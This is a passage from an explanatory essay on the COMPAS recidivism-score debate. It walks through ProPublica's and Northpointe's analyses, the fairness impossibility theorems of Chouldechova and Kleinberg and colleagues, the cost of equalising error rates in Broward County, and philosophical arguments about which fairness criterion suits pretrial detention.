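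This is good evidence that COMPAS did not overstate Black defendants' chance of arrest relative to white defendants'. The groups differ most in the low category, where Black defendants had more new arrests than white defendants with the same rating, the opposite of what overstatement would produce. ProPublica itself reported higher recidivism rates for Black defendants in every risk category.

The test could detect bias, since the same regressions show a clear example involving sex. At the same score, age and race, women's odds of rearrest were 0.61 times men's. ProPublica had also noticed this difference, estimating that 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it. The three criminologists did not conclude that COMPAS was biased against women, although it was by the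 standard they recommended.

Their results for violent crime are less reliable, because they used the file that omits people with non-violent new offences. In that file, 47% of Black and 38% of white defendants in the high category were arrested for a violent offence. The difference in adjusted odds was again not statistically significant.

### The other criticisms of ProPublica's method

Flores and colleagues raised several other objections, some stronger than others. They were right to question ProPublica's claim that the score performed differently by race. ProPublica based this claim on its finding that high-risk white defendants were 3.61 times as likely to reoffend as low-risk white defendants, while the figure for Black defendants was 2.99. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if there were really none, was just under 0.06. This is above the usual cut-off of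 0.05, and Flores and colleagues thought a much stricter cut-off was appropriate for a sample of more than 10,000.

They also objected that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scores for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This is a fair point about COMPAS, but ProPublica tested the scores on the people Broward County used them for. The county gave the scores to judges deciding on pretrial release, so the objection is at least as much a criticism of the county as of ProPublica.

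A third objection concerned collapsing the score's three categories into two. Flores and colleagues recommended doing the calculation twice, counting medium scores first as high and then as low. They got false positive rates of 42% for Black and 22% for white defendants the first way, and 14% and 5% the second. They took these results as a challenge to ProPublica's conclusions. The rates do fall sharply under the second method, but Black defendants have the higher rate under both, and ProPublica had already reported nearly the same thing.

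### ProPublica's answer

ProPublica answered the criminologists line by line in an annotated copy of their paper, listed in a Harvard course book as Angwin, *Pro Publica comments on “False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses”*. It made its main argument in a public reply to Northpointe. ProPublica accepted that more Black defendants would receive high scores because, as a group, they were more likely to be arrested for new crimes, but called this "true, but not the whole story". Among Black defendants, COMPAS had flagged 59%, but only 51% had a new arrest. Among white defendants, it had flagged 35%, but 39% had a new arrest. ProPublica argued that the score therefore overpredicted crime by Black defendants and underpredicted it by white defendants.

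The argument is weaker than it looks, because the share of people flagged depends on the threshold. In the tables that Flores and colleagues published, counting only high scores as flags means that 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants are flagged, well below the share of either group with a new arrest. Part of the contrast also comes from recidivists whom ProPublica should have left out of its file. Without them, COMPAS flagged 57% of all Black defendants, and 43% of all Black defendants had a new arrest. For white defendants, the figures were 32% and 30%. Leaving them out therefore increases the excess of flags over new arrests among Black defendants but removes the shortfall among white defendants.

 

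ProPublica mixed up denominators more seriously in the reply itself. It wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants were misclassified, compared with 23% of white defendants with comparable scores. Those figures are the shares of Black and white defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged as higher risk. Among everyone COMPAS flagged, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so ProPublica had the comparison backwards.

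ProPublica's central point holds despite these problems. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk, and neither reply removes that difference. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" and still be biased from that of a defendant.

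### Age and the regression

The 45% claim has held up less well. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives a formula for the violence score in which age, age at first arrest and several subscales each have a fixed weight. If the formula were accurate, each additional year of age would lower by the same amount the raw score, which Northpointe converts to a decile. Rudin and colleagues found a way to check this without knowing most of the questionnaire answers.

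Rudin and colleagues reasoned that the lowest raw score at any given age should belong to someone with no criminal history, whose first arrest was the current one and whose other answers added nothing to the score. These lowest scores form a curve when plotted against age, whereas a fixed weight for age would produce a straight line. For the general score, they estimated that each additional year of age lowers the raw score by 0.056 until about age 33, by 0.032 from then until 50, and by 0.021 after that.

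The estimate assumes that at most ages the data include at least one person with the lowest possible result on every subscale. The researchers could check this for criminal history but not for work, education or drug use, which ProPublica's data don't cover.

This kind of curve matters for the regression because Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age at assessment of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues criticise ProPublica for using a linear term for age, but its published model uses three age bands, which have much the same weakness. The regression treats a 27-year-old and a 33-year-old as the same age because both fall in the band from 25 to 45, but on the reconstructed curve the younger one's raw score is about 0.34 higher. The race coefficient can pick up some of that difference, along with the effect of any missing answers that vary by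 race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the estimated effect of age from the score and tested whether race helped to predict the remainder. Adding race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506, and they concluded that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, after accounting for age and criminal history. That conclusion is tentative, because a small gain in accuracy is compatible with a modest but consistent difference between groups, and criminal history did not predict the remainder well either. The 45% claim is best regarded as unproven, because the data can't separate the effect of race from that of the missing answers.

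None of this affects the error count, which doesn't require a model of how COMPAS works. The researchers object to how ProPublica interpreted that count. They argue that by controlling for age, ProPublica implied that a score may fairly depend on age, but that such a score will produce unequal error rates whenever one group is younger. They tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants, and its false negative rate was about ten points higher for white defendants.

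Rudin and colleagues' graph shows that this rule produces gaps about half the size of those for COMPAS. They acknowledge in the text that COMPAS looks worse, although their abstract describes the rule as being as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's definition. They add that a simple model using both age and prior offences is just as unequal as COMPAS. So age explains some of the gap, and criminal history may explain much of the rest, but this doesn't settle whether either factor justifies the gap.

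*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes a 2020 response from Northpointe's Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who said that the guide gave a "clearly informal description" of the violence score and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. This suggests that Rudin and colleagues were right about the curve. Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that COMPAS counts past arrests, while the reconstruction had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the score, so their earlier finding that criminal history mattered little may be partly due to counting charges.

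The company, equivant, has also said that, contrary to common belief, most of the questionnaire's 137 items concern a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The statement appears in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, written after a 2018 article compared COMPAS's predictions with those of lay people.

### A causal test

A regression can show that race and scores are correlated. A causal test is meant to determine whether a defendant's score would have been different if the defendant had been of another race. Nobody can observe that directly, and many causal explanations may fit the same data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) therefore uses partial identification, which estimates a range of answers compatible with the data and with an assumed diagram of causes.

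They split the gap between groups into three parts. A direct effect runs from race to the score with nothing measured in between. An indirect effect runs through something that race influences, such as a criminal record. A spurious effect comes from causes that race and the score have in common. The parts add up as follows, with a minus sign because the direct effect is measured in the reverse direction:

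total gap = spurious effect + indirect effect − direct effect

Rho and colleagues drew the diagram by running an algorithm that looks for causal structure in patterns of correlation, then using common sense to rule out some arrows, such as one from prior offences to race. They reduced each variable to two values, such as Black or not Black for race and above 5 or not for the score. Finally, they drew 4,000 samples of causal models that fit the data.

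Black defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than everyone else to score above 5. The estimated spurious effect was between 23.5 and 27.7 points. The direct and indirect effects were exactly zero, which follows from the diagram rather than the data. The diagram contains no path from race to the score, so the spurious effect had to equal the whole gap.

The conclusion therefore depends on what the diagram assumes about unmeasured inputs. It allows hidden variables to influence both race and the score in any way, which is more realistic than assuming that ProPublica's dataset contains every relevant variable. But it excludes any effect of race on the score that passes through a hidden variable. For example, if employers discriminate against Black applicants and COMPAS gives higher scores to people who struggle to find work, then race affects the score in a way the diagram leaves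 out.

Rho and colleagues caution that another algorithm might produce a different diagram. They also show that the conclusion depends heavily on the definition of fairness. According to their diagram, COMPAS is fair with respect to race under one widely used definition, which requires that changing a person's race leave the prediction unchanged. They still regard the spurious effect as evidence of bias, because a score could discriminate through something like a defendant's neighbourhood.

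### What both sides accept

Northpointe and the criminologists do not dispute ProPublica's counts. Northpointe explained the gap in error rates without denying it, and the criminologists found a similar gap in their own tables. ProPublica reported that COMPAS ranked Black and white defendants about equally well and that similar shares of those it flagged in each group had a new arrest. All three agree that Black defendants in the data were rearrested at a higher rate, and that an accurate score would therefore flag more of them. They disagree about the regression, and about whether a score that corresponds to nearly the same rearrest rate in both groups can still be biased if, among people who had no new arrest, it flags a much larger share of Black defendants than white defendants.

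## Why can error rates and predictive values not both be equal?

No revision of the COMPAS score could have fully satisfied both Northpointe and ProPublica, because predictive values and error rates are computed from the same four counts and are linked by the base rate. Chouldechova proved this for flags, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores at about the same time. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers in the 1960s and 1970s had already found that several definitions of fairness they proposed for educational and employment tests could not all hold at once.

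### An equation from the confusion matrix

Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have a new arrest is p × N, and the tool flags all of them except the share it misses, which is the false negative rate (FNR):

true positives = p × N × (1 − FNR)

The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes how many false positives come with them. At a PPV of 75%, for instance, there is one false positive for every three true positives. In general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true one:

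false positives = p × N × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate (FPR) divides this number by the (1 − p) × N people who have no new arrest. N cancels, which leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula holds for any group and any tool that makes at least one correct flag. The first factor is the odds of a new arrest, meaning the number of people who are arrested again for each person who is not. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the other two factors are equal, so the groups' false positive rates must be in the same ratio as their odds.

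The Broward County counts give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 1,901 ÷ 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 ÷ 1,488 = 0.649 | 1.63 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 805 ÷ 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 ÷ 505 = 0.691 | 0.85 |
| 1 − FNR | 1,369 ÷ 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 ÷ 966 = 0.523 | 1.38 |
| FPR (the product) | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

The last column breaks down the finding that Black defendants without a new arrest were nearly twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants without one. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. Among defendants who did have a new arrest, COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black defendants, which contributes another factor of 1.38. Its slightly higher PPV for Black defendants offsets some of this. Base rates therefore account for much, but not all, of the disparity at this threshold.

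Suppose now that COMPAS had the same PPV and the same FNR for both groups, at the values ProPublica reported for all defendants together, 0.61 and 0.374. With base rates of 0.514 and 0.394, the false positive rates would have to be:

Black defendants: 0.514/0.486 × 0.39/0.61 × 0.626 = 0.42

White defendants: 0.394/0.606 × 0.39/0.61 × 0.626 = 0.26

A gap of 16 percentage points remains, compared with 21 in the real data. Removing the 998 recidivists whom ProPublica should have excluded makes the conflict slightly worse, because both base rates fall but the ratio of their odds rises from 1.63 to 1.73.

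A designer can choose which of the three equalities to give up. In the calculation above, the false positive rates differ. For Black defendants to have the same PPV and false positive rate as white defendants, Chouldechova calculates, their false negative rate would have to rise from 0.28 to around 0.7. The third option is to let the predictive values differ. If both of COMPAS's error rates had been the same for Black defendants as for white defendants, it would have flagged 38% of Black defendants instead of 59%. Of those flagged, 70% would have had a new arrest, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants. Chouldechova thinks this option may be the best of the three in some cases, because the others can reduce the disparity among people who do not reoffend while increasing it among people who do, or the reverse. One way to equalize the error rates is to set a different threshold for each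 race, which has its own drawbacks.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues do not use a threshold. In their model, each person receives a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability of the outcome, and a fair score must meet three conditions: it is calibrated within groups, both groups have the same average score among people without the outcome (balance for the negative class), and both groups have the same average score among people with the outcome (balance for the positive class).

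A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available facts determine everyone's outcome with certainty. This theorem holds however the score is produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates and to a tool that takes race into account.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of the people in a group who don't have the outcome, and y the average score of those who do. Calibration means that if 100 people score 40%, then 40 of them have the outcome, and their scores also add up to 40. The same is true at every other score, so the scores of the whole group add up to the number of people with the outcome, p × N. Splitting the group by outcome gives the same total in another way:

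(1 − p) × N × x + p × N × y = p × N

Dividing by N and rearranging gives:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the left side is the same for both. If the base rates differ, the right side differs, and the equation cannot hold for both groups. The only exception is y = 1, where we cannot divide. The equation before the division then gives x = 0 and holds for every base rate. But prediction is then perfect, because everyone with the outcome scores 1 and everyone else scores 0.

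The invented three-level score from the first section, which was perfectly calibrated for groups with base rates of 50% and 40%, shows the equation at work:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| x, average score without a new arrest | 0.280 | 0.283 |
| y, average score with a new arrest | 0.720 | 0.575 |
| x/(1 − y) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Here the negative class is almost balanced, and the whole conflict shows up in the positive class.

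Equal base rates remove the contradiction, but they don't guarantee a useful score. Giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, but a judge learns nothing about any individual from it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that in some cases with equal base rates, no more informative score meets all three conditions.

### One threshold or the whole score

Chouldechova's identity concerns flags at a single threshold, so it applies directly to COMPAS, whose deciles are not probabilities. But PPV covers only the people a tool flags, which allows an exception. Suppose a tool flags exactly half of the people who will have a new arrest and nobody else, in groups with base rates of 50% and 40%. In both groups, the PPV is 100%, the false positive rate is zero and the false negative rate is 50%. Predictive parity and error-rate balance both hold, although the base rates differ.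 Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem rules out this exception because calibration also covers unflagged people, 33% of whom have a new arrest in the first group and 25% in the second. No real risk tool comes close to having no false positives, so the exception matters little in practice.

Their theorem also has a limit, since it compares average scores and not the errors that result from applying a threshold. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) use this in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* to reconcile calibrated scores with equal error rates. For example, suppose the base rates are again 50% and 40%, and in both groups a tool flags 60% of the people who will have a new arrest and 20% of those who won't. Among flagged people, 75% in the first group and 67% in the second have a new arrest. Among those not flagged, 33% and 25% do. If the tool reports those percentages as scores, it is calibrated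 in both groups, and a threshold of 50% gives equal error rates. Predictive parity fails, as the identity requires, and the average scores are also out of balance.

Smola and Smola extend the theorem to scores like COMPAS's, where a given score only has to correspond to the same rearrest rate in both groups. They also consider statistical parity, which requires the overall distribution of scores to be the same in both groups. When base rates differ, a score that satisfies statistical parity cannot also correspond to the same rearrest rates in both groups, and if its distribution is also the same in both groups among people with the same outcome, it carries no information about the outcome.

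They also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further criterion will detect the difference. This is true even with equal base rates. But this result depends on treating any statistical difference between groups as potential unfairness, which is a much broader notion than the one in dispute over COMPAS.

### Allowing small gaps

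Few people would insist on exact equality, so it matters how quickly the conflict fades when small gaps are acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version. If all three conditions hold to within a proportion ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than f(ε), or the average score of people with the outcome is at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where:

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

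At a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. The Broward base rates differ by 0.12, which is more than f, so a score that met all three conditions within that tolerance would have to be nearly perfect. At 5%, f is about 0.32, which exceeds the difference in base rates, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out for Broward.

In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted how many combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR on a grid were possible, across all pairs of base rates. The number rose from 3,640 when the groups had to match exactly to 199,314 when each measure could differ by up to ten percentage points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations were possible as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. Chouldechova had similarly found in the Broward data that letting the PPV differ slightly allowed a wide range of error rates.

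For example, a tool could stay within five points on every measure in Broward County with these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 64% | 59% |
| FNR | 55% | 50% |
| FPR | 27% | 23% |

The price is that it would miss 55% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, when COMPAS missed 28%.

Such a combination can be arithmetically possible even if no one could build a tool that achieves it. Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets, which did not include COMPAS, for groups of people whom a model could select while keeping all three gaps small. For a Ukrainian mathematics exam, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils differed by about 12 points, they found suitable selections of any size from 5% to 90% of the pupils. For a German-language exam, where the base rates differed by 18 points, they found none. The search used the true outcomes,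 which a real model does not have. Finding a fair selection this way proves that one exists, but not that anyone could find it from a defendant's age and criminal record.

*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (Hsu, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that adjusts a trained model's predictions to keep violations of statistical parity, error-rate balance and predictive parity small simultaneously. The paper reports little loss of performance.

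### Calibration with one equal error rate

Another way to relax the theorem is to keep calibration exact and drop one of the two balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, analyse this case by treating x as a generalised false positive rate and 1 − y as a generalised false negative rate. On a graph of one against the other, all the calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line whose slope depends on its base rate. Lines for groups with different base rates meet only where both rates are zero, which restates the theorem geometrically. One can still pick a point on each line so that one of the two rates matches.

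Their method reaches those points by making the score worse for the group with the lower error rate. It replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. In the three-level example, the generalised false negative rate is 28% in group A and 42.5% in group B. Equalising it means giving about 66% of the people in group A a score of 50%, whatever their records contain. This also raises the generalised false positive rate in group A from 28% to 42.5%, while the rate in group B stays at 28.3%, so the false positive rates, which were nearly equal, now differ.

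Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other method can do this with fewer errors, provided the score for the worse-off group can't be improved. They are unhappy with the result because the method withholds information about randomly chosen people in settings such as criminal justice.

Even this was impossible with COMPAS. They tried to equalise the generalised false positive rate, which was higher for Black defendants, by withholding information about white defendants. At most, this gives every white defendant the white base rate as a score, and their generalised false positive rate would still have been lower than that of Black defendants. They advised improving predictions for Black defendants with more data or more informative features.

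### The 2026 accounting identity

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the question of whether all the criteria can hold with a measure of how far they must fail in total. They assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. Then:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × (share of group 1 among people with the outcome − share of group 1 among people without it)

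Imbalance is the difference between the groups' average scores among people with the same outcome. Miscalibration is the difference between the groups' outcome rates among people with the same score. Both are weighted sums of these differences, with more weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is either 0 or 1. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget. It is zero only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, so Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case.

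A version for flags makes it possible to divide up the budget for COMPAS. Each defendant's score becomes the rearrest rate of everyone with the same flag, which is 62% for flagged defendants and 32% for the others. For the 6,150 Black and white defendants in the two-year file, this gives:

| Part of the identity | Value |
|---|---|
| Gaps in predictive values | 0.0116 |
| Gaps in error rates | 0.0147 |
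| Total budget (0.226 × 0.116) | 0.0263 |

The two parts are surprisingly close in size, given that the error rates differ by about 20 points and the predictive values by only four to six. They are close because a flag raises a defendant's estimated risk by just 30 points, so a 20-point difference in the chance of being flagged changes the average score by about six points. It is debatable whether this is the right scale, since a defendant who stays in jail because of a flag bears the full consequence, however little the flag changes the estimated risk.

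Elzayn and Goldin ran two sets of experiments on four standard datasets: COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing. In the first set, they trained four types of model on a growing number of features, leaving out the protected attribute. Total unfairness stayed close to the predicted value and shrank as the models became more accurate. This is mostly a check that the algebra still holds when its terms are estimated from finite samples.

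The second, more informative set of experiments used fairness methods from two software toolkits, AIF360 and Fairlearn. Methods that reduced one kind of unfairness tended to increase the other. They also tended to make the models less accurate, which increased total unfairness. Penalising a model for imbalance reduced the imbalance but increased miscalibration. On the COMPAS data, penalising imbalance only among people who had a new arrest reversed the direction of the imbalance among everyone else.

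These results suggest that accuracy helps fairness overall, even where it conflicts with a particular criterion. But the identity sums signed quantities, so a disadvantage for one group at some scores can cancel a disadvantage for the other group elsewhere, and the total can be small even when the gaps are large. The link to accuracy also depends on a yes-or-no outcome. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example with a continuous outcome in which an imperfect score is both calibrated and balanced even though the groups differ.

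### Which criterion, and whose base rates?

Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend one definition of fairness over another, and the mathematics does not determine which one to use. The choice depends on what happens to people after the tool scores them. Chouldechova considers a policy under which flagged defendants receive a longer sentence. The racial gap in average sentence among people who do not reoffend is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a flag added ten months in Broward County, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about two months more on average than white defendants with none. If a high score brings help instead of punishment, people lose out when the tool fails to flag them.

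*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws similar distinctions. It favours equal false positive rates for detention, suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and treats calibration as essential for a clinical score that a physician compares with a single threshold. Smola and Smola also think equal error rates may matter most in criminal justice. But no theorem refutes Northpointe's case for judging a score by its predictive values.

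The proofs also hold for any recorded outcome, even one unrelated to crime. Chouldechova points out that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures, so some defendants with no new arrest probably did reoffend. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in the other, the p in her equation is not the share of people who reoffended, and no one can detect the difference from the four counts in the confusion matrix.

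## Should error rates be equalised, and at what cost?

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) estimates what courts in Broward County would give up by equalising error rates across races. It treats pretrial detention as a trade-off between preventing violent crime and locking people up, and concludes that the best rule applies one risk threshold to everyone. When base rates differ, equal error rates generally require a different threshold for each race, so a court that equalises them has to prevent less violent crime or detain more people than it would under the single threshold.

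### One threshold for everyone

Suppose a court knows the probability p that a defendant will commit a violent crime if released. Let c be the cost of one detention, measured in crimes prevented. If society is willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime, c is 0.25. The net benefit of detaining the defendant is:

p − c

The court therefore does best by detaining everyone whose risk is above c and releasing everyone else. Race makes no difference, because if two defendants have the same p, detaining either one brings the same benefit and does the same harm.

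Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that if the court must also equalise false positive rates, the best rule still detains the riskiest people in each group, but with a cut-off that depends on race. Their proof shows how to improve on any other rule. For example, a court might detain ten people with a 10% risk while releasing thirty people of the same race with a 70% risk. Nine people in each set would not offend if released, so detaining the thirty instead of the ten leaves the false positive rate unchanged. It prevents 20 more crimes and detains 20 more people, which is a net gain because c is below 1.

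There is also a legal argument for a single threshold. With race-specific thresholds, a judge might release a Black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. American courts would probably subject such a rule to strict scrutiny, their most demanding test under the Equal Protection Clause.

The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that this can be wrong in particular cases, such as when a defendant is the sole carer for her children.

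### The estimates for Broward County

To estimate the effects of fairness constraints, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model on 3,377 Black and white defendants. It predicted arrest for a violent offence within two years from everything in the data except race, including the COMPAS violence score. For each constraint, they chose the thresholds that prevented the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data, setting the thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the effects on the rest.

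| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here means the single threshold would have released the person. The single threshold has its own drawback, which is that it detains 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it detains 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

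The percentages in the table correspond to fairly small numbers of people. By a rough calculation from the published rates, about 64 of every 1,000 defendants would be released under the single threshold and later arrested for violence. Equalising false positive rates would add four or five to that number. It would also mean detaining 42 people who would be released under the single threshold, and releasing 42 riskier people in their place. The average risk of the two groups differs by only about ten percentage points.

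The estimates cover equal false positive rates but not full error-rate balance, whose cost could only be higher. The sample's small size also suggests that it comes from ProPublica's faulty violence file, which omits people with a non-violent new offence and so makes violent rearrest look too common. It's unclear how much correcting this would change the estimates.

### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

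The gaps in detention and false positive rates under a single threshold are an example of infra-marginality. A threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, whose risk is close to it, but error rates and hit rates are averages that also depend on people far from it. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%, and two groups of 1,000 people have these risks:

| Risk | Group A | Group B | Decision |
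|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 400 | 700 | Release |
| 60% | 200 | 200 | Detain |
| 90% | 400 | 100 | Detain |

The results differ, although the court treats everyone with the same risk identically:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (detainees who would have reoffended) | 480 ÷ 600 = 80% | 210 ÷ 300 = 70% |
| False positive rate | 120 ÷ 440 = 27% | 90 ÷ 650 = 14% |

The court might seem harsher on group A if we compare only the false positive rates, but harsher on group B if we compare only the hit rates, because it seems to detain people in group B on weaker evidence. To equalise the false positive rates, the court would have to detain about 109 people in group B with a 20% risk, or release about 148 people in group A with a 60% risk.

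Groups with equal base rates can still have different false positive rates. If everyone in a third group had a 35% risk, its base rate would be the same as group B's, but the court would detain nobody in it, so its false positive rate would be zero. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same effect with two simulated populations that have equal average risk.

Infra-marginality was already a known problem in studies of human decisions, where researchers have to infer the threshold rather than look it up, as they can with an algorithm. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, found that infra-marginality could make comparisons of hit rates misleading in data on 4.5 million North Carolina police stops.

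A single threshold on estimated risk may treat people with the same true risk differently if the estimates are poor. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers stay closer to a single threshold on true risk.

### A stronger case against equal error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that requiring equal error rates can hurt both groups. In their Broward example, the best threshold for everyone is a 25% risk of violent rearrest. The best way to equalise false positive rates is to use 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its argument only makes sense in this order.) White defendants with a risk between 17% and 25% would then be jailed unnecessarily. Black defendants with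 a risk between 25% and 31% would be released, and if their victims come mostly from Black communities, as Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose, those communities would also be worse off.

They also show that a false positive rate can fall because of a harmful change in policing. Suppose 1,000 Black defendants would not reoffend and a court detains 300 of them, a false positive rate of 30%. Police then start arresting more Black people for minor drug offences, which adds 500 defendants who would not reoffend. If the court releases all 500, the rate falls to 20%, even though the court still detains the same 300 people and 500 more have been arrested.

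The model's AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.76) than for white defendants (0.75), so Black defendants' higher false positive rate was probably not due to the model having less useful information about them. Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised the false positive rates by discarding information about Black defendants, but only once the AUC had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. By then, the Black defendants detained were no longer the riskiest ones.

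Calibration alone is not a sufficient test of fairness. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a hypothetical court that detains everyone above a 30% risk, in a place where the reoffending rate is 20% among both Black and white defendants. The court divides Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores what it knows about individual white defendants and scores them all at 20%. It detains only Black defendants, even though the scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone. The case for a single threshold therefore depends on using the available information about everyone. COMPAS also overstates women's risk. Women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5, so a single threshold holds women to a stricter standard.

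In a longer paper with the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extend the criticism to other formal definitions of fairness. They argue that these definitions typically lead to policies that are "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that some other policy would do better on every goal.

### The case for comparing error rates

The single threshold still burdens the two groups unequally. Among defendants who would not have been arrested for a violent crime, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be detained. The calculation behind that rule adds up the harm from detention regardless of who suffers it. A court could reasonably object to concentrating needless detention in one group and accept somewhat more crime to avoid it. The theorem establishes which rule a court should use if it has a particular aim, but not that the aim is right. Corbett-Davies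 and colleagues say that it is unclear which course is best in any given situation.

The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. He imagines a teacher grading two sections of a course. The first has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and the second has the reverse. In both sections, 20% of the Bs the teacher gives go to papers that deserved an A. The teacher therefore gives a wrong B to 2 of the 20 A papers in the first section and 4 of the 10 in the second, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. A student in the second section who wrongly got a B can complain about the mistake. But Long thinks he can't complain of unfairness between sections, because he has no reason to wish he had been in the first, where the teacher would have graded him the same way.

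The example is persuasive for grades but less so for arrests, because a paper stays the same when it moves to another section, while a defendant's record may depend on his race. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a Black defendant who will not reoffend does have a reason to wish he had been white, since he might then have had a shorter record and a lower score. Long would treat this as a fault in the score. He thinks COMPAS is probably miscalibrated for offending, even though it is calibrated for arrest, and wants the miscalibration corrected directly.

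Long also considers the intuition that people who will not reoffend should all face the same chance of detention. He agrees that if a court knew who these people were and still had to detain some of them, it should choose by a fair lottery. But a court knows only their estimated risks, and equalising the chances means treating people with the same estimated risk differently. A defender of error-rate balance can reply that needless detention does the same harm whether or not the court could have known it was needless. Long would presumably answer that this harm is a reason to detain fewer people or predict better, but not to prefer one group's errors to another's.

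In Long's most effective example, the state uses the risk score to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising false positive rates would then require a higher threshold for Black defendants, so fewer of them would get the money. This is a strong objection to requiring equal false positive rates everywhere, but it doesn't rule out requiring them for detention, where a false positive harms the defendant.

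There is more agreement here than the dispute suggests. Long accepts that needless detentions may do more damage in a community that already has many of them, and that this could justify a higher threshold for detaining its members. Corbett-Davies and Goel also allow for different thresholds if detaining Black defendants does more social harm. On this view, the thresholds should reflect the harm done, and the resulting error rates need not be equal.

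Other philosophers doubt that either criterion is adequate. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, points out that people don't usually regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that using such predictions for punishment or policing violates a person's right to be treated as an individual, so no fairness measure can justify it.

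### Is the cost overstated?

Arrest records pose a different problem for the single threshold. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, a uniform threshold on the risk of arrest is a stricter threshold for Black defendants in terms of actual offending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, conclude that constraints may not reduce the accuracy that matters. (The article first appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2025, and an online version followed in August 2026.)

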